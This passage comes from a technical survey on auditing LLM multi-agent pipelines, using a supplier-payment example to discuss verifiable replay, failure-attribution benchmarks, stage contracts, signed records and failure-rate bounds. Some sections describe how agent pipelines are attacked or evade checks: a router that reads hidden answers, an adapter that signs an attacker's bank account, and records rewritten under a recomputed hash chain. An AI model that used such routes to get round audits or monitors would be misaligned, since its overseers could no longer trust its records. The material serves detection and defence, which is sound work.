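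Verde sends all the hashes in a round at once, although it could search by halves. Each round has fewer than 100 hashes, so this is quicker than exchanging messages about one at a time. With 20 saved states per round, the companies rerun less than 6% of the job to settle a dispute. Saving 100 states reduces that to less than 1.1%, but increases the storage needed for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

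Each hash covers only one training step, so the referee would miss a divergence that began and ended between two saves. The referee can still settle the dispute, because at least one company must have made an error at any real divergence.

#### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The method works only if honest companies get exactly the same numbers, but different graphics processors (GPUs) often produce different ones. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With 32-bit numbers, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1. GPUs split long sums into parts and may combine them in different orders.

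Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order wherever it affects the result. This prevents some work from running in parallel and makes it slower. They measured the extra time compared with standard software:

| Model | Task | Extra time on a small GPU (T4, 16 GB) | Extra time on a large GPU (A100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Producing outputs | 74% | 84% |
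| DistilBERT | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Producing outputs | 218% | 58% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Producing outputs | Not reported | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Not reported | 126% |

An overhead of 100% doubles the running time, and the client also has to pay at least two companies for every job. This still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that a single company did the work correctly, which requires at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. But the version that Arun and colleagues tested handles only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per company, whereas large models usually run on several GPUs, often with numbers shorter than 32 bits.

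#### What the referee can guarantee

The client is sure to get the correct result if at least one company is honest. If all of them are dishonest and return different results, the referee will accept a wrong one. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

"Correct" here means that the company ran the specified computation. Verde could reveal that the company running stage 1 had secretly replaced the agreed model with a cheaper one. But if the agreed model drops the inspection condition, two honest companies running it with the same random seed will produce the same omission and matching hashes. Stage 1's output therefore still needs to be tested against the contract.

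*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) also assumes one honest party, but it studies a question closer to that test, which is how to choose the better of two models when checking the truth is expensive. In the simplest method, two competing parties report what each model answers on a sample of cases and what the right answers are. If the parties disagree about any of these values, the client checks one disputed value and then relies on whichever party was right. A buyer could compare two versions of stage 1 this way and would need a lawyer to read at most one contract.

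These results are mathematical proofs, but when both models have very low error rates, the honest party may need an impractical amount of computation to find the better one. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

### Loops, parallel stages and unrecorded inputs

Chen et al. and Wang et al. both assume that exactly one component acts at each step. This is true of the payment pipeline but not of many real systems.

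Loops are the easiest exception to deal with, because after a run their rounds form an ordinary chain. But the first fault in that chain may be unimportant. A pipeline that drafts, reviews and revises a text will contain early errors by design, so Wang and colleagues assign no responsibility for an error that a later step corrected. When a planning model and a helper get stuck in a loop of repeated errors, they hold the planner responsible if it kept giving essentially the same instruction, and the helper responsible if it kept failing while the planner tried sensible alternatives.

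When components run at the same time, there may be no single first fault. Suppose two stages read the contract in parallel, and one drops the inspection condition while the other gets the amount wrong. The trace gives only a partial order, so neither fault counts as first and the auditor should report both. In Ng's car example, the two detectors don't depend on each other, so either can be A in his procedure. He notes that swapping them may change the results slightly, but considers both versions useful. Replay also becomes less efficient if stages share a memory, because correcting one entry may mean rerunning every stage that read it.

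Unrecorded inputs do the most damage, because the auditor can't test a stage against what it actually received, and a replay may leave out something that influenced the original run. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such inputs in model cascades, where a small model answers each question first and a program called a router then decides whether to run a check or call a larger model. In their tests, the team computed all the models' answers in advance, so a badly built router could look at the larger model's answer, or even the correct one, before deciding.

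One part of the audit checks the order of events in the log. For example, it checks that the router read an answer only after paying for the call that produced it. This check misses any read that wasn't logged, so the other part replays the router's decisions with the same visible information and random choices, but changes one piece of information the router shouldn't have access to. If a decision changes, the router must have had access to that information. The earliest decision that changes shows where the leak began.

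Hu and colleagues tested the audit by inserting faults into recorded runs. It detected 99.8% of both the faults that left evidence in the log and the hidden readings that didn't, and it flagged none of the clean runs. However, the faults were artificial, and the method assumes that the recording software is trustworthy. A router's pass also covers only the kinds of hidden information that the auditor tried changing.

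The same test works on the payment pipeline. The auditor gives stage 4 the risk summary from the trace, with the same random seed, and removes the inspection clause from the stored contract. If the decision changes, stage 4 has access to the contract by a route that the trace doesn't show. If the decision stays the same, the auditor can't rule out such a route, because stage 4 may have read the contract and ignored the clause.

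## How accurately failures are traced to a component

An auditor can test the four stages of the payment pipeline by hand. Other systems run for more than a hundred steps, and their builders may have hundreds of failed runs to explain, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the fault, mostly with language models. The automated auditor receives the record of a failed run and must identify the component at fault and the step where it went wrong. For the €48,000 payment, the correct answer is stage 1, at the step where it extracted the terms.

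### The Who&When benchmark

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this task and published Who&When, a collection of 184 labelled failed runs. The runs were attempts to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests for AI assistants. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialised agents. Chen and colleagues counted an average of about 10 language model calls per CaptainAgent run and about 29 per Magentic-One run.

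Zhang and colleagues adopted the reversal rule, under which the step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts divided the runs. For each run they named an agent, a step and a reason, and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the unsure cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run.

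The benchmark's two main measures are agent accuracy, the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. The agent is easier to identify because a system has only a few agents and each acts many times. A method can therefore pick the wrong step but still identify the right agent.

The first tests used three kinds of prompt, which had the model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first it judged mistaken, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the mistaken step. On the Magentic-One runs, no method found the right step more than 8.8% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The leading reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and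 DeepSeek R1, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

### What full records add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log alone.

They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to fill this gap. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a programming system called SWE-Agent. For every step, it records the complete input, including the instructions, the earlier messages and any context the software added. Each run also comes with the agents' settings, the system's design and code, and a working copy of the system. The team recorded the inputs by placing a small program between each system and its language model to copy every request and response. This required no changes to the agents, so the builder of the payment pipeline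 could record its inputs the same way.

The team then hid parts of the record and measured how much accuracy fell. The automated auditor in this test was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, run as an agent that could look up any step. It also had the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, the test results.

| What the auditor could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
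| No task description, settings or design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for finding the agent and 13 for finding the step. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 76%, is the relative gain in step accuracy, from 17% to 30%. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information than finding the agent does, but this is true only in relative terms.

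Hiding only the inputs lowered the auditor's step accuracy by 11 points. This is the most direct evidence that recording inputs helps, because the runs, the labels and the model stayed the same. But even with the full record, the auditor named the wrong step in 70% of runs.

The auditor also used the working copies to test up to three suspected errors. It changed the input to steer the system around each one and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, and hardly changed agent accuracy. The team did not replay the runs to the end because they had found that many failures came from the system's design and that a correct repair often did not rescue a long run.

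In Magentic-One, accuracy also depended on where in the run the fault occurred. The auditor identified the faulty step in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as a bad division of the task, may have no visible effect until much later. Stage 1's omission is an error of this kind. Position made little difference in the other two systems.

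### Reading, graphs and a small trained network

The simplest method is to ask a model to read the log, but the model has to follow a long text and separate the original error from its consequences. More complex methods divide up that work.

Wang and colleagues first have a language model turn the log into a causal graph. The model splits the run into subtasks, records each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and draws an arrow wherever one step used another's result. It also describes what a correct result for each subtask would have looked like. The method then searches backwards from the end of the run for subtasks that don't match their description, and within those for the agent and step that may have caused the failure. Finally, it discards steps that only passed on an earlier error and errors that a later step corrected.

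In the payment pipeline, if the model described stage 1 as "supplier, amount and every condition on payment", the missing clause would stand out. If it wrote "supplier, amount and currency" instead, stage 1 would pass even though the clause is missing. The model also guesses the arrows from the text of the log. A fixed pipeline with a full trace doesn't need this step, because the trace already records which stage received what.

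The graph contributed only part of the improvement. In tests where the model knew the correct answer, it found the right step in 24.6% of CaptainAgent runs with the graph alone and 52.0% with the full method. On the longer Magentic-One runs, a model with only the graph named the right agent 37.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a model that just read the log. The full method uses roughly three times as many tokens as a single reading.

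Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, use a language model only to convert the text of each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. A small neural network reads the sequence in both directions, compares each step with all the others, and gives every step a score:

final score = error score + β · change + γ · position

The network estimates the error score. "Change" measures how abruptly the network's internal description of the run shifts around a step. "Position" falls evenly from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last, which favours early steps. The researchers choose the weights β and γ, and the step with the highest combined score is identified as the source of the failure.

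The network learned from 4,168 artificial failures, which a language model made by rewriting failed runs with a different error and labelling that error. StepFinder takes 0.6 seconds for a CaptainAgent run, compared with 2.9 seconds for a single reading by GPT-4o, but the times are almost equal on Magentic-One runs. Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for the two kinds of run and do not mention a separate set of runs for tuning, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

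*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reported better results on the same runs. The method starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back the information that step relied on. A language model marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one of them corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The two searches produce at most four candidate causes, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

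All the methods in this table were tested on the full set of runs without access to the correct answer to the question. The figures are step accuracy, and those in the first four rows come from Zhu and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Language model | CaptainAgent runs (126) | Magentic-One runs (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 15.1% | 4.6% |
| Reading the whole log at once | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 2.9% |
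| Reading one step at a time | GPT-4o | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| StepFinder | Small model, for conversion only | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| Causal graph (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Error propagation (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The table compares the methods on the same runs but with different language models, so it can't show how much of the causal graph's lead over direct reading comes from using a newer model. The choice of model matters, because when Liao and colleagues ran their method with three other models, its step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs dropped to about 40%. On the Magentic-One runs, their method leads the causal graph by only two runs, 19 to 17. The Magentic-One set is so small that chance alone could move a score of 33% by about 12 points in either direction.

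Repeated replay may locate failures more accurately on long runs. Wang and colleagues cite FAMAS, a method that runs each failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. With the correct answer available, FAMAS found the right step in 41.4% of Magentic-One runs, compared with 29.3% for the causal graph, but it used about eight times as many tokens.

Direct reading has improved a lot since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Step accuracy was 43% to 52% on CaptainAgent runs and 25% to 39% on Magentic-One runs. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, about half of each collection, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. But they suggest that a strong model with a plain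 prompt may now do about as well as the elaborate methods did with older models. Zheng and colleagues write that the commercial models are only modestly better than small open ones on the longer runs, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that no small model scored above 11% there.

A method's score also depends heavily on which collection of runs it is tested on. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that StepFinder found the right step in 52.7% of runs from a different collection, TracerTraj. Its accuracy ranged from 41.7% on programming tasks to 74.6% on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues' own network, which treats the steps before and after a suspect step as separate kinds of evidence, reached 63.3% overall. None of these results comes from a pipeline that processes contracts, so they are a poor guide to how well any of the methods would do on supplier payments.

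### What a model relies on when it names a step

Zheng and colleagues also looked inside seven small open models, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters, to find out why they so often name the wrong step. They took the model's hidden state at the end of each step and trained a probe on it. A probe is a very simple classifier, in this case a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that failing steps score higher than others. On a new run, the probe selects the step with the highest score.

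The probes found the right step far more often than the models did when asked:

| Step accuracy across the seven models | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for each model | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
| Probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |
| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |

The last row comes from an experiment on attention. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Zheng and colleagues searched for heads that concentrate on the failing step just before the model answers, and for heads that contribute most to the step number the model then writes. Their intervention, grafting, takes a vote among up to five heads of the first kind and pushes heads of the second kind towards the winning step. Grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs.

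So part of the error seems to arise late, between the layers where the model picks out a step and those where it writes its answer. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The experiments do not fully support that name, because the probes were trained on labelled runs and the researchers also used labelled runs to choose the heads, while the prompted models had no such help. A hidden state may also reflect which agent is acting and how far the run has got, both of which can help predict the label. Chen and colleagues found that the decisive steps in Magentic-One cluster early. In StepFinder, removing the preference for early steps lowered accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 29.6% to 27.0%.

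A probe could therefore score well partly by favouring early steps by certain agents, without detecting any mistake. Testing a probe given only the step's position and the agent's name would check for this, but Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test. An automated auditor that worked this way would correctly blame stage 1 for the €48,000 payment, but it would also blame stage 1 for a payment where stage 4 had ignored a clear warning.

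The study covers only small models. It can't explain the errors of the commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders can't examine.

### How reliable the labels are

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people find the task hard too. In the first round of labelling for Who&When, the three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they disagreed about some of those when they voted. They then discussed the disagreements until they agreed, so the published labels are unanimous.

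Chen and colleagues measured how well their annotators agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for the agent responsible for the failure and 0.64 for the step where it occurred. But they also describe dividing the runs among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one independent label.

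Part of the disagreement comes from the task itself. Sometimes correcting any one of several steps would have saved a run, but the benchmark accepts only one of them. An automated auditor that names another gets no credit, even though fixing that step might have been just as useful. Zhang and colleagues' formula selects the earliest such step, but their account of the labelling describes the experts as selecting the most severe mistakes, and they admit that severity can be subjective. TraceElephant uses the inevitability rule instead, so the two benchmarks can label the same run differently.

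Another problem with the formula in Who&When is that it assumes the later steps also change "to ensure correctness" once the suspected step is corrected. If stage 2 of the payment pipeline would have dropped the inspection clause too, a real replay with only stage 1 corrected would still end in a payment. Under the formula, stage 2 would behave correctly, so stage 1 would count as the decisive error.

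The experts who labelled Who&When did not test their labels by replaying the runs. Liao and colleagues describe the labels as expert judgement, and their own method also only asks a model to imagine the repair. If correct repairs often fail to rescue long runs, as Chen and colleagues found, then some of the labelled steps might not meet the label's definition, which requires that repairing the step would make the run succeed.

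Labels can come from experiments instead. According to Jiang and colleagues, the labels for a method called AgentTracer came from replaying runs with corrections and from inserting faults. An inserted fault has a known origin, but it may not resemble the faults that working systems produce on their own.

The missing inputs also limit the scores. If a fifth of the Who&When logs don't contain enough information to locate the fault, even a perfect reader would have to guess on those runs.

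### Using an attribution

At its current accuracy, automated attribution can help a person decide where to look first. When Zhu and colleagues had StepFinder list its three most likely steps, the list included the right one in 60.3% of CaptainAgent runs and 30.5% of Magentic-One runs. Going by the study's random baseline, three steps picked at random would include the right one about 45% of the time in the CaptainAgent runs, which are short, and about 14% of the time in the longer Magentic-One runs. StepFinder's list therefore more than doubles the reviewer's chances on the longer runs. When GPT-4o read the log and named three steps, it included the right one in 28.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, which is worse than random.

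The reviewer can then test each suspected component against its recorded input and confirm a fault by replay. If all three pass, the reviewer has to check the rest of the run.

Unchecked attributions are too unreliable for assigning blame. Even in the best results in the table, the wrong step is identified in half of the shorter runs and two thirds of the longer ones. Liao and colleagues' method identifies the right agent more often, in 67% and 74% of runs, but a buyer who used it to decide which supplier should bear a loss would still blame the wrong one in at least a quarter of cases.

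Collecting attributions over many runs doesn't correct errors that are biased in one direction. An auditor that misses most early faults, as Chen and colleagues' did on Magentic-One, could make the late stages look worse than they are. The builder might then spend months improving stage 4 while stage 1 keeps dropping conditions.

Most of these methods also assume that the run failed. StepFinder always gives some step the highest score, so it would flag a step even in a run where every stage worked correctly. In the payment example, someone would first have to notice that the money had gone out too early.

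## Contracts and error bounds for the whole pipeline

Failure attribution starts after a payment has gone wrong, but a builder can also write a contract for each stage in advance. The contract states what the stage may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output, so that a check can stop the run when its output doesn't meet the guarantee. In the payment pipeline, these stage contracts are separate from the supplier contract that stage 1 reads.

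*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and it must guarantee that every refund stays within the authorised limit. The guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. If a refund is too large because the service supplied the wrong limit, the agent has kept its contract and the builder needs to repair the service.

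### How stage contracts fit together

Suppose the buyer wants the property P, that no payment goes out while a condition in the supplier contract is open. If A stands for a stage's assumption and G for its guarantee, the stage contracts establish P when the pipeline's input satisfies A₁ and

G₁ ⇒ A₂, G₂ ⇒ A₃, G₃ ⇒ A₄, G₄ ⇒ P

Stage 1's assumption holds, so its guarantee holds, so stage 2's assumption holds, and so on to P. These stage contracts would work:

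| Stage | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract terms | It has the complete supplier contract | The output gives the agreed sum and every condition on payment |
| 2. Compute sum due | The input gives the agreed sum and every condition | The output gives the correct sum due and every condition |
| 3. Write risk summary | The input gives the correct sum due and every condition | The summary gives the correct sum due and every condition |
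| 4. Approve payment | The summary gives the correct sum due and every condition, and the buyer's records are accurate | It approves only that sum, and only if the records show that every condition is met |

Stage 2 never receives the supplier contract, but it can still meet a guarantee about the contract's conditions. The guarantee assumes that stage 2's input is complete, so stage 2 only has to pass on every condition in that input.

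In the €48,000 run, stage 1 broke its guarantee by writing "€48,000 payable to the supplier". Checking that guarantee would have stopped the payment. The later stages did not break their contracts, because the assumptions those contracts relied on were false.

The check has to compare stage 1's output with the supplier contract. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proves a theorem that explains why a later check can't replace it. If two supplier contracts differ only in the inspection clause and stage 1 reduces both to the same text, a later stage that sees only that text can't tell them apart. It has to refuse both payments or risk making one of them too early.

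Now suppose the builder writes weaker stage contracts that cover only the supplier, the amount and the currency. Stage 1 must extract these three correctly, stages 2 and 3 must pass them on, and stage 4 must approve only payments that match them. Each guarantee still implies the next assumption, and all four stages met these contracts in the €48,000 run. Together the contracts prove that no approved payment goes to the wrong supplier or has the wrong amount, but they don't prove P, because G₄ no longer implies it. A builder will find this gap by working back from P to stage 1, but will miss it by checking only that neighbouring stages fit together.

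*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) adds three conditions. A stage's guarantee, together with a separate condition on the hand-off, has to imply the next stage's assumption, since a program between the two stages might cut off part of the text. One agent's permissions must not include anything the next agent's rules forbid. A stage's output after it recovers from an error must also satisfy the next stage's assumption. If stage 1 times out on a long supplier contract and retries with only the first ten pages, its second output still has to list every condition.

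### Rules that a program can check

Judging whether stage 1 has listed every condition takes a person or a model, but a program can check simpler requirements. Xiao and colleagues build contracts from tests with definite answers, such as whether an agent has called a certain tool, whether a field matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. They combine these tests into rules about order, such as requiring approval before a refund. Their system turns each contract into a small state machine that advances one step with each action. This machine can block a forbidden action during a run or check the trace afterwards.

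Some rules can't be checked conclusively until the run ends. For example, if every payment needs a receipt, a receipt that is missing just after the payment isn't yet a violation, because it may still arrive.

The payment pipeline could have a rule that stage 4 may not approve anything until a lookup in the buyer's records shows a passed inspection. This would have stopped the €48,000 payment despite stage 1's mistake, because the rule doesn't use stage 1's output. But it would also block every invoice for goods that need no inspection. To exempt those, the rule would have to use information about which supplier contracts require an inspection, and in this pipeline that information comes from stage 1.

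*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) describes a way to check a recorded run against rules. The record alternates between states and actions. A program splits it into transitions, each made up of a state, the actions taken in it and the next state, and tests every transition against every rule. Each test returns true or false, so an auditor can see which transition broke which rule. The program always finishes on a finite record, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of rules and the length of the record.

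One kind of rule forbids an action in a certain state. For the payment pipeline, such a rule could forbid the action "approve payment" in the state "condition open". A record in which stage 4 approves a payment in that state would then fail. But if the record doesn't mention conditions, the rule never applies, and the method counts rules that don't apply as satisfied.

The paper's example shows how much the result depends on the description of the state. An agent that knows the truth shares a lie, which breaks a rule against informed agents sharing lies. Mendez and Brännström then add the agent's emotional state to the record and limit the rule to agents without an inner conflict, so the same action becomes valid for an agent whose record includes one. They make this change to show that a richer description can improve the rules. A builder could excuse an early payment the same way, by adding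 the state "urgent" and exempting urgent payments, so an auditor should also check who changed the rules and when.

The method has been tested only in small trials, on examples about misinformation. Someone also has to translate the text of each hand-off into states and actions before the program can run. If a model does this translation for the payment pipeline, it could omit the inspection clause, just as stage 1 did.

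### Signatures and hash chains

All these checks depend on genuine records. A component can sign a record by using a secret key to compute a code from it, called a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. A hash chain is a series of linked codes, like the one used to compare two runs by bisection, and it reveals any change to earlier records. The auditor needs a copy of the latest code stored where the keeper of the records can't alter it. Otherwise, the keeper could rewrite the records and recompute the whole chain.

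Neither method shows that a record is true. If stage 1 signs the false statement "no conditions on payment", the signature is good evidence that stage 1 produced it and that nobody has changed it since. This helps in a dispute between the companies that run the stages, but it doesn't expose the error. The watermarks for caches have the same limitation.

Zheng and Yang, the founders of the security company ZAST.AI, describe how a fraudulent payment could carry a valid signature. A policy check approves a transfer to a merchant identified by a short name. The next component, an adapter, should replace the short name with the merchant's bank account, but it inserts an attacker's account instead and signs the result. The operation is still an ordinary transfer, but nothing in the record proves that the account belongs to the merchant. A permit issued at this point would authorise payment to the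 attacker's account.

### CONTINUITY

Zheng and Yang's prototype, CONTINUITY, requires that proof. Each stage's contract lists its assumptions, its guarantees, the fields it must preserve, and the fields it may change under a stated rule. The adapter may replace the merchant's short name only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking the name to the account. A verifier program works out which fields have changed, so it doesn't rely on the adapter to report its own changes.

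The test pipeline has three stages:

| Stage | What it needs first | What it must preserve or may change | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | An authenticated request, with verified sources and context | Preserves the identities, the sources of values, the original authority, the action and the context | The context is intact |
| Gateway | Memory's guarantee | Passes on the destination as a short name and keeps the current policy | The policy allows the action |
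| Adapter | The gateway's guarantee | May change the destination from a short name to an address, with proof from the directory | The action is in its final form |

A stage may reduce the authority it receives but not increase it, and it can't remove the label from untrusted data.

Before any run, a simple program checks that each stage can get the fields and guarantees it needs from earlier stages. This static check can find design errors, such as a gateway that needs a guarantee no stage provides. It can't replace checks at run time, because the values don't exist yet. In the payment pipeline, a static check could confirm that stage 1's output format has a field for conditions, but not that stage 1 will fill it in correctly. CONTINUITY therefore checks the signatures, values and changes in every run, and a failed stage passes on no guarantee. Just before the action takes effect, the final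 component rechecks that the policy and the permission are current.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings, including payments and email, with 20 variants per setting, or 2,560 attacks in all. None caused a harmful action under CONTINUITY. The best of six incomplete designs, which combined a policy check with a permit for the exact final action, let 65.6% of the attacks succeed. CONTINUITY completed all 700 legitimate tasks and held back all 200 unclear ones for further checks. Verification took a median of about 4 milliseconds.

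The team then switched off one protection at a time. Without the contract checks, attacks succeeded again in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. The number was the same when instead the system stopped tracking where values came from, or when it left a route to the action unguarded.

The result of zero in 2,560 shows that the prototype enforces its own rules on the test cases, but it doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the defence, made the variants by changing details such as names and amounts in a template, and did not run a language model. The prototype would still let the €48,000 payment through if the terms entering the system already lacked the inspection clause, because it preserves what trusted sources have signed, whether or not that is true.

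### Adding up the chances of failure

Stage 1 has to interpret ordinary language, so nobody can prove that it will always keep its contract. Testing can limit how often it fails. Let q_k be the chance that stage k breaks its contract in runs where all earlier stages kept theirs. In every run with a broken contract, some stage is the first to break one. For stage k, the chance of being first is

P(stage k is first) = P(all earlier stages keep their contracts) · q_k ≤ q_k

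Only one stage can be first in a given run, so the chances add up:

P(any stage breaks its contract) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄

Unlike the product rule, the sum doesn't require the stages to fail independently. They could all run on the same model and fail on the same supplier contracts. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use such conditional chances for three layers of safety checks around a single agent. They multiply the conditional chances of success to get an exact figure. The sum gives a slightly looser limit but is easier to work with.

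The test inputs have to match the conditions in the definition of q_k. To test stage 3, the buyer needs outputs that stage 2 produced in runs where stages 1 and 2 met their contracts, in the proportions in which they occur. Faulty outputs that a tester has corrected don't qualify. If stage 1 fails mostly on long supplier contracts, for instance, a test set that includes corrected outputs will have a larger share of long supplier contracts than stage 3 would receive after error-free runs.

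A stage with failure rate q passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n such tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is

q_max = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. To have 95% confidence in the total for four stages, the buyer can divide the 5% risk equally, which leaves 1.25% per stage, or 98.75% confidence. If each stage passes 300 tests without a failure, the limits are

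1 − 0.0125^(1/300) ≈ 1.45% per stage

4 · 1.45% = 5.8% for the pipeline

If the buyer instead runs the whole pipeline 1,200 times and finds no premature payment, the limit on the chance of one is

1 − 0.05^(1/1200) ≈ 0.25%

This is about 23 times lower. Each stage got a quarter of the 1,200 tests, which makes its limit about four times as high, and adding the four limits together multiplies the total by four again. The stricter confidence level accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

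The comparison isn't quite fair, because a full run uses four stages and a stage test uses one, if saved outputs serve as its input. With the same number of stage runs, the difference is smaller:

| Tests, all without failure | Stage runs | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 for each stage separately | 1,200 | 5.8% |
| 300 of the whole pipeline | 1,200 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 of the whole pipeline | 4,800 | 0.25% |

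End-to-end tests also cover problems outside the stage contracts, such as a supplier contract that reaches stage 1 with a page missing. The sum would need a separate term for these problems.

Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise use the end-to-end result when they have one, and results for the parts only when they don't. In one experiment, four copies of a model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks, a direct count that supports a lower limit of about 50% on the rate at which all four succeed. Their method could guarantee only 24.6% from the success rates of single copies and pairs, and 41.2% with the results for groups of three added.

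#### Credit for a checker

A builder may want to lower the total by adding a second model that checks stage 1. Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of one model, with the first passing its output to the second. The first copy failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Part of the gap may come from the second copy receiving bad output from the first, but copies that worked separately also tended to fail together. Using a different model weakened this tendency but did not remove it.

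To work out how much a checker helps, the buyer therefore has to test it on cases that stage 1 got wrong.

### What stage limits offer in return

Stage tests show where the risk is. If stage 1 fails 3 of its 300 tests and the other stages fail none, stage 1's limit rises to about 3.2% and the pipeline's to about 7.6%, so the builder knows to improve stage 1 first. Three premature payments in end-to-end tests would reveal a problem, but someone would have to examine the traces to locate it.

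Testing each stage separately can also reduce retesting after a change. If the builder replaces the model at stage 4, the limits for stages 1 to 3 still hold, and 300 new tests of stage 4 are enough. An end-to-end limit would no longer apply, so the buyer would have to test the whole pipeline again.

The saving is smaller when the change comes earlier in the pipeline. A new model at stage 1 might still meet its contract but phrase the terms differently, and the later stages were tested on the old phrasing. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts keep their structure when a model changes, but the success rates have to be re-estimated from new runs.

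Some stages may not need statistical tests. If stages 2 and 4 are ordinary programs, someone may be able to prove that they keep their guarantees for every input that satisfies their assumptions. Their failure rates are then zero, and the buyer can divide the 5% risk between stages 1 and 3. If each of those two stages passes all 300 of its tests, the limit on the whole pipeline's failure rate falls from 5.8% to 2.4%.

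### When the limits no longer apply

A limit holds only for the mix of cases tested. Suppose one in ten of the tested supplier contracts had an open condition, so only about 120 of the 1,200 end-to-end runs could have ended in a premature payment. With no failures in those 120 runs, the limit for such contracts is about 2.5%. If the buyer takes on new suppliers and the share of contracts with open conditions rises to half, the limit for all payments rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%, even if the pipeline handles each kind of contract as well as before.

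Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tie every certified limit to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions, and arrangement of components. The limit no longer applies if any of these changes. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small departure from an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires a way to measure how far an input has departed from the assumption, and they know of none that works for the meaning of language. Counting changed words, for example, is a poor measure because deleting "only after inspection" from a long supplier contract removes just three words but changes when the buyer has to pay.

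The tests also have to be independent. Separate runs on randomly chosen supplier contracts can be independent even if the model's output is partly random. Bensalem and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that language models break this requirement because they can produce different plans from the same instructions. Repetition in the test set is a more practical problem. If 300 supplier contracts come from ten templates, they may provide little more evidence than ten contracts.

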